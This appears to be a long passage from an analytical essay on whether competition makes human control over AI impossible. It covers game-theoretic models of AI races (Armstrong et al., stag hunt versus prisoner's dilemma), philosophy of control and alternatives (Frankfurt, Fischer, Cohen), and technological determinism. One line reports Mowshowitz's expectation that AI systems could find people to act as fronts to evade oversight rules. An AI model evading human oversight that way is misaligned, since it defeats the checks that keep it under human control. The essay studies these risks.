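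The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss many defects and reveal little about how hard the code will be to maintain. The company replaced human reviewers with software reviewers, so the results don't show what happens when code gets no review at all.

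The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending on AI coding tools. Evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of about eight percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so some of it may reflect who submits AI-written code.

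Flat error rates offer only limited reassurance about human control, because developers also use review to learn what their colleagues have built. A company that reviews less can keep its error rate steady while fewer of its people understand its software. Any resulting harm may take years to appear, but the extra output appears immediately, so a competitor that keeps reviewing carefully could lose its customers before the harm shows.

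### Races in which the first to finish wins

The lender who hasn't automated can fall behind for years and still serve half the city. She would face much more pressure if the first lender to automate won the whole market. Many people think AI development resembles a winner-take-all race of this kind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of it.

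In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

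Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut only does damage if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so it costs *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or full safety if that number exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

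With *μ* = 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 take every precaution. At an enmity of 1, they reduce their precautions to *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and therefore bears less of the risk it creates. A higher *μ* makes the race safer because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

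More information also makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 2. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the chance is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If both capabilities are public, the chance is about 42%. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so it takes large risks whenever its rival is close behind. When enmity is lower, disaster can be less likely with public capabilities than when each team knows only its own.

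A team in the model can choose full safety, but it will win less often, and a more reckless team may build the AI instead. The model doesn't include the option of leaving the AI unbuilt, so we can't use it to learn whether the teams would rather not race at all.

### Racing at an expected loss

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race to the bottom in which companies cut safety until winning is barely worth it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) may cut safety even further than that. AGI means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks.

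In one model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

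Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. An example with invented numbers, separate from their model, illustrates this. A firm gains 10 if it builds AGI safely before its rival, and nothing otherwise. Every firm loses 30 if there is a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is 30% if one firm builds AGI and 35% if two firms race.

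If both firms race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.65 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −7.25. A firm that stays out while its rival builds expects −0.3 × 30 = −9. Each firm therefore does better by racing, although both would get 0 if neither built anything. This is a negative-sum race, a competition that leaves every participant worse off than an agreement they could have made.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. The extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, but they make it more dangerous once the number of firms passes a critical level. The spare money that lets a lender keep its loan officers might therefore only speed up an AI race among many firms.

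In the model, a single firm also has some influence. If it can commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be credible, because a rival gains nothing from relying on a promise that the firm will drop next month.

How much one firm can achieve this way is uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs make this transition in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each lab may put into research would extend the transition to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. If only one lab slows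 to the common pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize works, so they may not slow down at all.

The pressure in these models comes largely from the prize for being first, and that prize may be smaller than the models assume. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, AI competition has no finish line, because competitors quickly copy each other's advances and AI products have few of the network effects that would protect a leader's market. Gan's results partly support this argument. In the model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But real labs publish late and keep a good deal secret. Competitors may also have a reason to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026),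 in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms sometimes delay releasing an AI system to learn from their rivals' experience.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. A stag hunt is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too, but a hunter who hunts the stag alone catches nothing.

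The two-firm example can be either game, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be for the firms. The table shows what one firm expects in each case.

| | Catastrophe costs 30 | Catastrophe costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | −2 | 4 |
| Both race | −7.25 | −0.25 |
| It stays out while its rival builds | −9 | −3 |

When the loss from a catastrophe is 10, the firm wants to build even if its rival has stopped, because building is then worth 4 and stopping is worth 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to stop needs inspectors and penalties because each side gains by cheating. When the loss is 30, building alone is worth −2, so a firm that is sure its rival has stopped wants to stop too. This is a stag hunt, in which an agreement could hold without penalties, but each side still needs good evidence that the other is keeping to it.

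*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates that the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad doom would be. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size. One reader replied that a leader who expects superhuman AI to cure ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

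The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, although people often give that as the reason for racing. But in a stag hunt, fear of losing still makes an agreement to stop harder to reach, because each firm needs more confidence that the other will stop. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 30, a firm should stop if it is at least 47% confident that its rival will stop. If a rival's success also lowers the firm's payoff by 10, it needs to be about 73% confident. An agreement would still be stable once both firms trusted it.

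Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for two countries. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* from the added risk. The first country to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

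(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a coordination game like the stag hunt if *c* is larger. With *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.2, for example, the left side is 18. A shared cost of 10 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 25 gives a coordination game.

In a repeated version of the model, countries choose in every round whether to accelerate or develop steadily, until one of them builds AGI. A country might then hold back because, if it accelerated, its rival would punish it by accelerating in all later rounds. This threat works only if steady development is beneficial enough in the meantime, and it works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain for punishment, so an agreement is easier to sustain early.

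Evidence about which game the companies are playing is limited. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives who spoke at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard. Their answers fit a stag hunt, but an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to give them.

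Even in a stag hunt, the firms may fail to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each of two rational firms can see immediately when the other stops, neither pushes the technology past a definite level. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar delay in its model, because AI firms keep their newest systems private for a while. In that model, if the firms initially trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

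In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which gives them a reason to stop too. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model learn how close the competition is, so a narrow leader has a reason to cut safety. An agreement should therefore let inspectors confirm that a lab has paused without revealing how far ahead it is. Fudenberg and Koh add that faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

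The stag hunt gives less reason for hope about everyday delegation. A lender that replaces its loan officers with software usually faces no shared catastrophe that would make it regret automating when other lenders don't. If all the lenders automate and all regret it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if their owners and customers all prefer the software, there is no dilemma. Even if AI labs stopped racing towards dangerous systems, banks and hospitals could keep handing decisions to the systems they already had.

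### When the alternative disappears

A unilateral alternative is a different course that one actor can take whatever the others do. It becomes harder to take whenever restraint brings a burden that competitors avoid, but it disappears only under narrower conditions. The manual lender loses hers only if review costs more than she earns, no borrowers will pay the difference, no law imposes the same cost on her rival, and the losses outlast her reserves. Keeping her officers is then no longer a survivable alternative, meaning one that leaves her able to act afterwards. Losing an alternative in this way is called foreclosure.

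An army can lose its options much faster than a company can. If it waits for an officer's approval before firing, it may lose its missile defences in one afternoon, and it can't make up for that by charging more or serving a smaller market. But an army whose enemy is far weaker may have enough margin to keep an officer in charge of every shot.

An AI lab may be able to stop building AI on its own and survive, but still be unable to prevent the catastrophe it fears. In the example of the two firms, where a catastrophe counts as a loss of 30, the firm that stays out loses only 1.75 in expected value, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 35% to 30% because its rival keeps building.

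The actors still have a joint alternative, meaning a different course they can take only if enough of them take it together. For the two lenders, a law requiring human review would be an example. Borrowers would pay about $22 more per loan, and both lenders could keep their officers, as long as no lender not covered by the law could offer loans in the same city.

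## Whether control needs a real chance to choose otherwise

Once loan officers cost more than the manual lender can earn, she can keep them and go out of business, or dismiss them and carry on. Suppose that every company and government is in her position with AI. One could then argue that human control over AI is worse than unlikely, because the idea contradicts itself. The argument runs as follows:

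1. To control something is to be able to direct it otherwise.
2. An alternative counts only if whoever takes it survives.
3. Under competition, any actor that restrains AI loses its place to one that doesn't.
4. So no actor controls AI.
5. Humanity acts only through such actors.
6. So sustained human control over AI is a contradiction.

The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, but parts of it come from published writers. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz quotes Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", which is nearly the same as step 3. Mowshowitz adds that every company, person and government will have to put AI in charge or lose to others who do. But he describes people losing control by handing it over, while in step 4 an actor lacks control even before it hands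 anything over, because it would be displaced if it kept refusing.

Step 5 resembles Mowshowitz's answer to the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz replied that no single body was in charge, but that people's preferences and decisions together did the most to shape events. He doesn't draw the conclusion in step 6. He thinks people can still keep their influence, but only by acting together, which "will be very difficult to do". Steps 1 and 2 adapt ideas from philosophers who wrote about freedom and responsibility without AI in mind.

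### Forced to do what one already wanted

Step 1 closely resembles a principle in moral philosophy that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), both sides of the free will debate usually took this principle for granted until about 1970. Frankfurt (1969) argued against it with a thought experiment in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*.

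In an example from Frankfurt, Jones is deciding whether to do something. Black wants him to do it and can tell in advance what he will decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it, perhaps with a threat or a potion, or by tampering with his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black played no part in what happened.

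Frankfurt notes that a machine could take Black's place, as could natural forces with no will or design behind them. A market could too. Suppose the owner of a lending company compares her loan officers' decisions with a program's, finds the program fairer, and dismisses the officers. She doesn't know that a rival was about to cut its rates so far that she would have had to dismiss them within a year to stay in business. She couldn't have kept both her officers and her business, but she is still responsible for dismissing them, because the rival's plan didn't affect her decision.

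Philosophers still dispute the story. One common reply, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom", is that Black needs some sign that Jones is about to decide the other way, and Jones could have given that sign, so he had a slight alternative. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* rejects Frankfurt's strategy altogether and holds that his stories shouldn't change the mind of anyone who already accepts the common-sense principle.

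The dispute matters less for step 1, which is about control. Frankfurt himself concedes that what action Jones performs "is not up to him". One can accept everything he argues about responsibility and still deny that Jones controlled the outcome.

John Martin Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) shows how someone could agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control. Fischer later divided control into two kinds. His *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), which draws on his work with Mark Ravizza, connects responsibility with the kind that doesn't require alternatives.

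Fischer's example is a driver who turns right in a car with a hidden fault. The steering works normally when he turns right, but the car would also go right if he tried to steer it any other way. The driver has guidance control, which Fischer calls control of the car, because he guides it. He lacks regulative control, or control over the car, which is the power to guide it somewhere else. Step 1 is therefore false for guidance control and true by definition for regulative control.

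### A society that wants to automate

Guidance control requires responsiveness to reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived their tracking condition from this requirement. Fischer tests for it by imagining the person's own way of deciding at work in situations where there is good reason to act differently. The person must act differently in at least one of them, and must recognise reasons in a fairly coherent pattern. Fischer leaves Black out of these imagined situations because Black played no part in the real decision.

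Suppose a country's people want automation but would have had to accept it anyway. Its voters and company boards have studied the evidence and prefer cheaper loans and quicker medical diagnoses. They don't know that their industries would have moved abroad within ten years if they had refused. If evidence of serious errors would have turned them against automation, they pass Fischer's test and have guidance control. They can't later blame competition for their decision, because it didn't influence them.

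Unlike Black, real competition rarely stays in the background. An owner sees her rival's rates every morning, and a minister hears about foreign laboratories every week. Frankfurt proposed a principle that covers such mixed cases: a person isn't responsible for an action if he did it only because he couldn't have done otherwise. If he had to do it but also did it because he really wanted to, he may well be responsible. Frankfurt also observed that people sometimes cite the lack of an alternative as an excuse when they know it wasn't their reason.

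A chief executive who tells her staff that competition leaves her no choice may be using it as an excuse if she would have automated for the savings alone. Suppose the government proposes a law that would remove the competitive pressure by making every lender in her market pay for human review. If she lobbies against it, competition probably wasn't her only reason for automating.

The country that wants automation still couldn't choose otherwise if it changed its mind. The fault in the steering makes no difference while the road bends right, but the driver will leave the road at the first bend to the left. People who want automation in 2026 may want something else in 2046, because of failures that nobody foresaw or because a new generation has different tastes. Guidance control over the original decision won't help them then. So a narrower version of step 1 still holds. Control that lasts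 through changes of mind requires regulative control, at least on the occasions when people would use it.

Some philosophers think people lose something when they have no real alternatives, even if they never change their minds. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall imagines a person who has hardly any significant options but happens to lead the life he wants. Wall thinks this person still lacks a kind of control, because he can't shape that life himself. Someone who deliberated over several options, then learned that only the one he picked had been open, would also feel his choice had lacked something. A contented passenger might disagree, but Chin and colleagues' definition of control fits Wall's view because it excludes foregone conclusions.

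Wall also distinguishes continuing to make one's own decisions from living in a way one once freely chose. Someone who freely signs away all her later decisions has the life she chose, but she no longer runs it. A country could likewise vote, freely and with good information, to let AI make every decision from then on. Its people would have chosen their future but would no longer control it. Wall accepts binding commitments that leave enough options open, because making commitments is one of the ways people run their lives. A country that signs a treaty limiting its use of AI gives up some options, but it can keep many others.

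### When a costly option stops being an option

A mugger says "your money or your life", and his victim hands over the wallet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to discuss whether the victim could have refused. In one context people would say he could, because he controlled his arm and knew how to refuse. In another they would say he couldn't, because he valued his life far more than his money, as any reasonable person would. Threats also vary from mild to overwhelming, and nobody has found a non-arbitrary point at which the person threatened can no longer refuse.

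As Schmidt (2020) explains in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, the philosopher Ian Carter measures freedom by counting the sets of things that a person can do together. The victim can keep his money or his life, but the mugger has removed the option of keeping both. Likewise, the manual lender can keep her officers or stay in business, but she can't do both. An owner who would rather close than let software judge her neighbours can still keep her officers, so she still decides what her own firm does, although she no longer influences how anyone else in the city lends.

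Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described two people whose options are inadequate for different reasons. A man falls into a pit and stays there for the rest of his life. He has enough food, but he can choose only things like whether to eat now or later, or whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her all the time. Her choices matter enormously, but they are all about staying alive. Raz thought neither could lead an autonomous life.

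The example of the hounded woman supports step 2. She could stop running at any moment, but the animal would kill her, so that option gives her no control over her life. An AI lab may be in a similar position if its managers make momentous decisions every week and every decision is aimed at staying ahead of a rival.

The man in the pit can survive any choice he makes, but he has no say over anything that matters. A company's board would be in the same position if it chose only the colours of the app while software decided everything else. So a survivable alternative isn't enough for control, even if it is necessary.

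Nobody pushed or tricked the man into the pit, so Wall concludes that bad luck can deprive people of control over their lives without anyone interfering. A market can do the same even if everyone in it means well. Wall thinks the difference between interference by other people and natural obstacles matters less than philosophers usually suppose. Raz may have thought it mattered more, since *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds that his account of autonomy depends heavily on relations between people.

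These examples are persuasive partly because the people in them would die. When a company closes, its people survive. The owner of a bankrupt lender is poorer and has to look for work, and the managers of an AI lab that stopped would mostly find other jobs. They lose something valuable, but they are much freer than the woman on the island. A country that expects to lose a war is closer to her position, because its people may be killed. Step 2 is therefore more convincing for armies than for companies.

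Serena Olsaretti uses two examples to distinguish being free to leave from staying voluntarily. In the first, a woman lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave and would like to, but she stays because she knows she would die on the way. Olsaretti holds that she doesn't stay voluntarily, because her only reason for staying is that she has no acceptable alternative. In the second, a woman lives in a city surrounded by an electrified fence. She can't leave, but she stays voluntarily because she has everything she wants and has no wish to go.

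These women's options determine whether they are free, but not whether they stay voluntarily, which depends on their reasons for staying. An owner who dismisses her officers to avoid ruin is like the woman in the desert city. She compares the alternatives and signs the letters, so she has made a choice, though not a voluntary one. Similarly, a lab's managers could have the choice to stop, as Mowshowitz wrote, and still not continue voluntarily.

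### How bad displacement has to be

The argument works only if "losing one's place" in step 3 means the same as "not surviving" in step 2. If both mean going out of business, step 2 is plausible but step 3 is often false. A lender that grows a little more slowly than its rival can lose market share for decades without closing. If both mean losing the lead, step 3 is true more often, but step 2 becomes implausible. A runner can choose to stop and help a fallen competitor even though she gives up first place by doing so.

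Both steps are true only when competition is very harsh, as in a war between equals or a market where no lender can afford human review. How often powerful technologies have created such competition is a historical question.

Even then, step 4 is too strong. An owner who can't afford loan officers may still be able to tell the software to ignore expected bonuses, or to give a fuller explanation to people it turns down. She lacks regulative control over whether software decides, but may have it over how. A driver on a one-way street can't turn round, but he can still brake, change lanes and choose where to park. Step 4 would follow only if competition also left the owner no choice about how the software decides.

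### From each actor to all of them

G. A. Cohen's *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) is about the Marxist claim that workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour. Schmidt quotes Cohen's best-known example, in which ten people are in a locked room with a single heavy key. Any of them can pick it up, open the door and leave, but the door lets only one person out and then closes for good. Because nobody tries, each of the ten remains free to leave, but they aren't free to leave together.

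Cohen thought workers were in much the same position. There were more ways out of the working class than workers trying to use them, so each worker was free to leave, for example by opening a small shop. But the whole class couldn't leave that way. Cohen (1985) defended the claim that each worker was free to leave in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* after George Brenkert disputed it. Ehring explains in *Are Workers Forced to Work?* that Cohen's analysis makes the Marxist claim that workers are forced to sell their labour ambiguous, because workers need not be forced individually even though they are forced collectively.

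Companies in a race can be in the opposite position:

| | One acting alone | All acting together |
|---|---|---|
| People in Cohen's room | Can leave | Can't leave |
| Companies in a harsh race | Can't stop and survive | Can stop and survive |

Cohen's example shows that people can't always do together what each of them can do alone. The companies' situation shows the reverse, that a group can sometimes do what none of its members can do alone. When everyone at a football match is standing, a spectator who sits down can't see the pitch, but they could all see if everyone sat down.

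This mistake occurs between steps 4 and 6. In step 3, an actor that restrains AI loses its place "to one that doesn't", so the step doesn't apply if every actor restrains AI. In the earlier example of two AI firms, each did worse by stopping alone, but both would have been better off if neither had built anything. Step 5 doesn't repair the argument, because even if humanity acts only through companies and states, those companies and states can act together.

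### The alternative that nobody can organise

A defender of the argument can reply that a joint alternative is no use if nobody can organise it. Suppose a hundred people are in a burning theatre. They could all get out alive by filing through the doors in order, but there is no time to arrange this, so everyone runs and some people are crushed. No one person could make everyone walk, and the others would have trampled anyone who walked alone.

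The reply is stronger if a group can be free or unfree only when it can make decisions, a view that Schmidt attributes to the philosopher Frank Hindriks. A company or a state can make decisions, but the crowd in the theatre can't. "Humanity" and "the AI industry" look more like the crowd, so on this view there is nobody who could have the joint alternative.

Schmidt measures a society's freedom by adding up the freedom of its members, including what they can do as part of a group. A lab's freedom to take part in a joint stop depends on its rivals, just as a skater's freedom to perform in a formation depends on whether the other skaters join. The possibility of all the labs stopping at once doesn't by itself make any of them free to stop, but a lab may be able to get the others to join.

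A lab risks very little by promising to stop if every rival stops, because it can carry on if they refuse. The promise is therefore an alternative that a lab can choose on its own and survive, and if all the labs make it and can check on one another, they would all stop. As Mowshowitz read it, Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make this promise, because slowing down "only if" the whole industry does so doesn't commit the company to slow down when the others do. The people in the theatre can't exchange promises because they have only seconds to act, but AI labs have had years to do so.

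A joint stop would still depend on every lab's continued goodwill. Schmidt analyses this kind of dependence using Philip Pettit's theory of domination, in which a person is less free if someone else has a power to interfere with her choices that she can't control. In Cohen's room, anyone can imprison the other nine for good by walking out. Schmidt concludes that the ten are unfree even while they all sit still. Any lab could likewise undo a joint stop by secretly starting work again. Its rivals would then have to choose between falling behind and resuming the race.

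But not every dependence on others makes people unfree. John Gray objected to Cohen that the subscribers to a telephone system can't all use it at once, and nobody thinks this makes them unfree. Schmidt agrees that it doesn't, because the other callers have very little power over any one subscriber and rarely act together to use that power. A single lab that breaks an agreement has far more power over the other labs.

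Schmidt says we can control another person's power in three ways, by preventing interference, stopping it once it starts, or imposing consequences afterwards. A homeowner has all three kinds of control over a visiting friend because she can keep the door shut, ask him to leave, or call the police if he breaks in while she is on holiday. Labs would have similar control over one another if inspectors had to approve large training runs, could halt one in progress, and could have the company fined. The more of this control the labs have, the closer a joint stop comes to being a real alternative for each of them.

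Two cases by the philosopher Alison McIntyre, which Fischer discusses, help to decide whether a failure to organise excuses anyone. A forest ranger decides not to light a backfire that he thinks would stop a forest fire. In the first case, his fuel has leaked away and his matches are wet, so he would have failed if he had tried. In the second, his equipment works, but a neurologist is watching him and would have prevented him from deciding to light the backfire. The neurologist doesn't have to intervene, because the ranger decides against it by himself. McIntyre thinks the ranger isn't responsible for failing to stop the forest fire in the first case but is responsible in the second, because there a backfire would have worked if he had decided to light one.

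A single lab is like the ranger with wet matches if the race would go on without it. Its managers aren't to blame for failing to end the race, though they may be to blame for not trying. Together, the labs are like a ranger with working equipment, since the race would end if they all decided to stop. Distrust might have prevented that decision, as the neurologist would have prevented the ranger's. But distrust excuses the labs only if it actually held them back, so if they never wanted to stop, they can't excuse themselves by saying they wouldn't have managed to agree.

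### Incoherent, infeasible or unstable

A plan is incoherent if its description contradicts itself, like a plan to have people review every loan without employing anyone. It is infeasible if the description makes sense but nobody can carry it out with the means available. A plan for 42 loan officers to review a million applications a day is infeasible, because at 20 minutes per application the work would take about 42,000 officers. A plan is unstable if people can carry it out but it tends not to last. For example, an informal agreement between two lenders to keep their loan officers would be unstable if each could gain customers by quietly breaking it.

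Step 6 is a claim of incoherence, so one consistent counterexample is enough to refute it, even if it is unlikely. Suppose two lenders compete in a city where the law requires human review. People decide the loans, both lenders survive, and the voters can repeal the law if they change their minds.

A defender could answer that the lenders in this city aren't really competing, because the law has removed the competition over human review. If "competition" means a situation in which no restraint can survive, then it is true by definition that people under competition can't choose restraint and survive. It is also true by definition that no bachelor is married, but a bachelor can still marry. Competitors may likewise be able to leave this kind of competition by agreeing on common rules, though the definition doesn't settle whether they can do so in practice.

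The argument also doesn't show that lasting human control is infeasible. That would require premises about what competitors can promise, verify and enforce, and Mowshowitz gives reasons of this kind elsewhere in his article. He expects rules that require human oversight to be expensive and hard to enforce, because countries compete and AI systems can find people to act as fronts for them. He also thinks it would be much harder to stop people from using AI than to stop companies from developing it. These objections are serious, but better inspection or a change in politics could weaken them, whereas neither would help if the idea of human control contradicted itself.

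Mowshowitz also thinks humanity may already have no way out that it is "plausibly willing to take". Being unwilling is different from being unable. If every government could support an agreement but none wants to make the sacrifices it requires, the agreement is feasible and people are choosing not to have it. If each government wants the agreement but doesn't trust the others, they have a coordination problem that inspectors might solve.

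The argument is stronger as a warning about instability. When each actor gains by dropping its restraints while the others keep theirs, any agreement is under constant pressure. For example, an agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and an 8% chance of lasting 50. If better enforcement lowers the annual risk to 1%, the chance of lasting 50 years rises to about 61%.

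A collapse matters less if people can repair the agreement. At a 5% annual risk of collapse, with repairs taking a year on average, the agreement would be in force about 95% of the time. But if companies irreversibly hand decisions over to AI before the agreement is repaired, the repair may come too late to restore human control. Mowshowitz worries about irreversible steps of this kind, such as making very powerful AI available to everyone.

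The instability also depends on the payoffs, since an agreement in a stag hunt can last without penalties once the actors trust one another. The argument therefore shows that a single actor in a very harsh competition can't keep people in charge and survive while its rivals carry on. For humanity as a whole, it shows only that control is likely to be unstable wherever actors gain by breaking an agreement and nobody can prevent or punish it.

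## Whether societies have turned down powerful technologies

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water eventually reaches the valley floor. If they are right, rivals could jointly choose an alternative to AI only in theory, because no group of rivals will ever give up a technology this useful. They hold a strong version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that societies have to adapt to it.

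The three founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends with a job advertisement. This is a reason to check their examples, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### The case for inevitability

Different inventors often come up with the same invention at about the same time. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Barnett and colleagues conclude that an invention soon follows once its prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

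Societies that have never met also come to resemble each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Barnett and colleagues list bans that failed. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, but Protestantism kept growing. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, then gave up within five years as the software spread online. They accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but argue that this happened only because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute,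 and many countries built them.

From these cases they derive the rule that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They expect AI that replaces workers to fit this rule better than AI that assists them. For example, a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, while a better vacuum cleaner still needs someone in the room to use it.

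### Invention, use and form

The essay combines the claims that somebody will invent a technology, that everybody will end up using it, and that its form and timing are fixed. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

Simultaneous invention is evidence only about invention, and more about individuals than about societies. If Hall had given up, Héroult would still have found the process. If five teams each have an even chance of producing an invention within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. If one team quits on principle, the chance is still 94%. But a law or a shared norm that cut every team's chance to 5% would reduce the overall chance to 23%. Hall and Héroult faced no such law, so their case isn't evidence of whether one would have worked.

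The failed bans have a similar weakness, because none of them was an agreement between rivals to give up a technology. Britain and the United States each tried to keep a technology from other countries while using it at home, and the Catholic censors had no power over Protestant printers. Even one country acting alone has sometimes kept a technology secret for a very long time. China kept silk production from spreading to the West for centuries, although anyone who copied it could have made a fortune.

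Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, uses an example from Barnett and colleagues' own essay to dispute the idea that everybody ends up using a technology. The essay lists the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented. People in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but built no carts, even though the Maya laid an almost straight road more than 60 miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs.

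The wheel shows that a useful invention can go unused for centuries. But nothing suggests that anyone rejected carts because of the harm they might do, so it isn't a case of restraint. People who had carts, ships and guns also came to rule the people without carts, which is roughly what a determinist would predict.

Drago has a stronger case on the form and timing of technologies. He argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, since "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." Governments subsidised wind and solar power long before either could compete with coal. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes the mechanism that made this work. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If the fraction is 20%, ten doublings reduce the cost to about 11% of what it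 was, so early sales can make a technology cheaper than its competitors.

Nuclear plants were getting cheaper until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number being built, so builders had fewer chances to learn. Which technology is easiest to adopt in one decade therefore depends partly on what people bought in earlier ones.

### Competition as the mechanism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a more careful account of technological determinism. He observed that people mostly use the term to criticise someone else's view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, for instance, rejects determinism and treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Dafoe proposed treating determinism as a matter of degree, so that people can ask how far technology follows its own course and how strongly it shapes a society.

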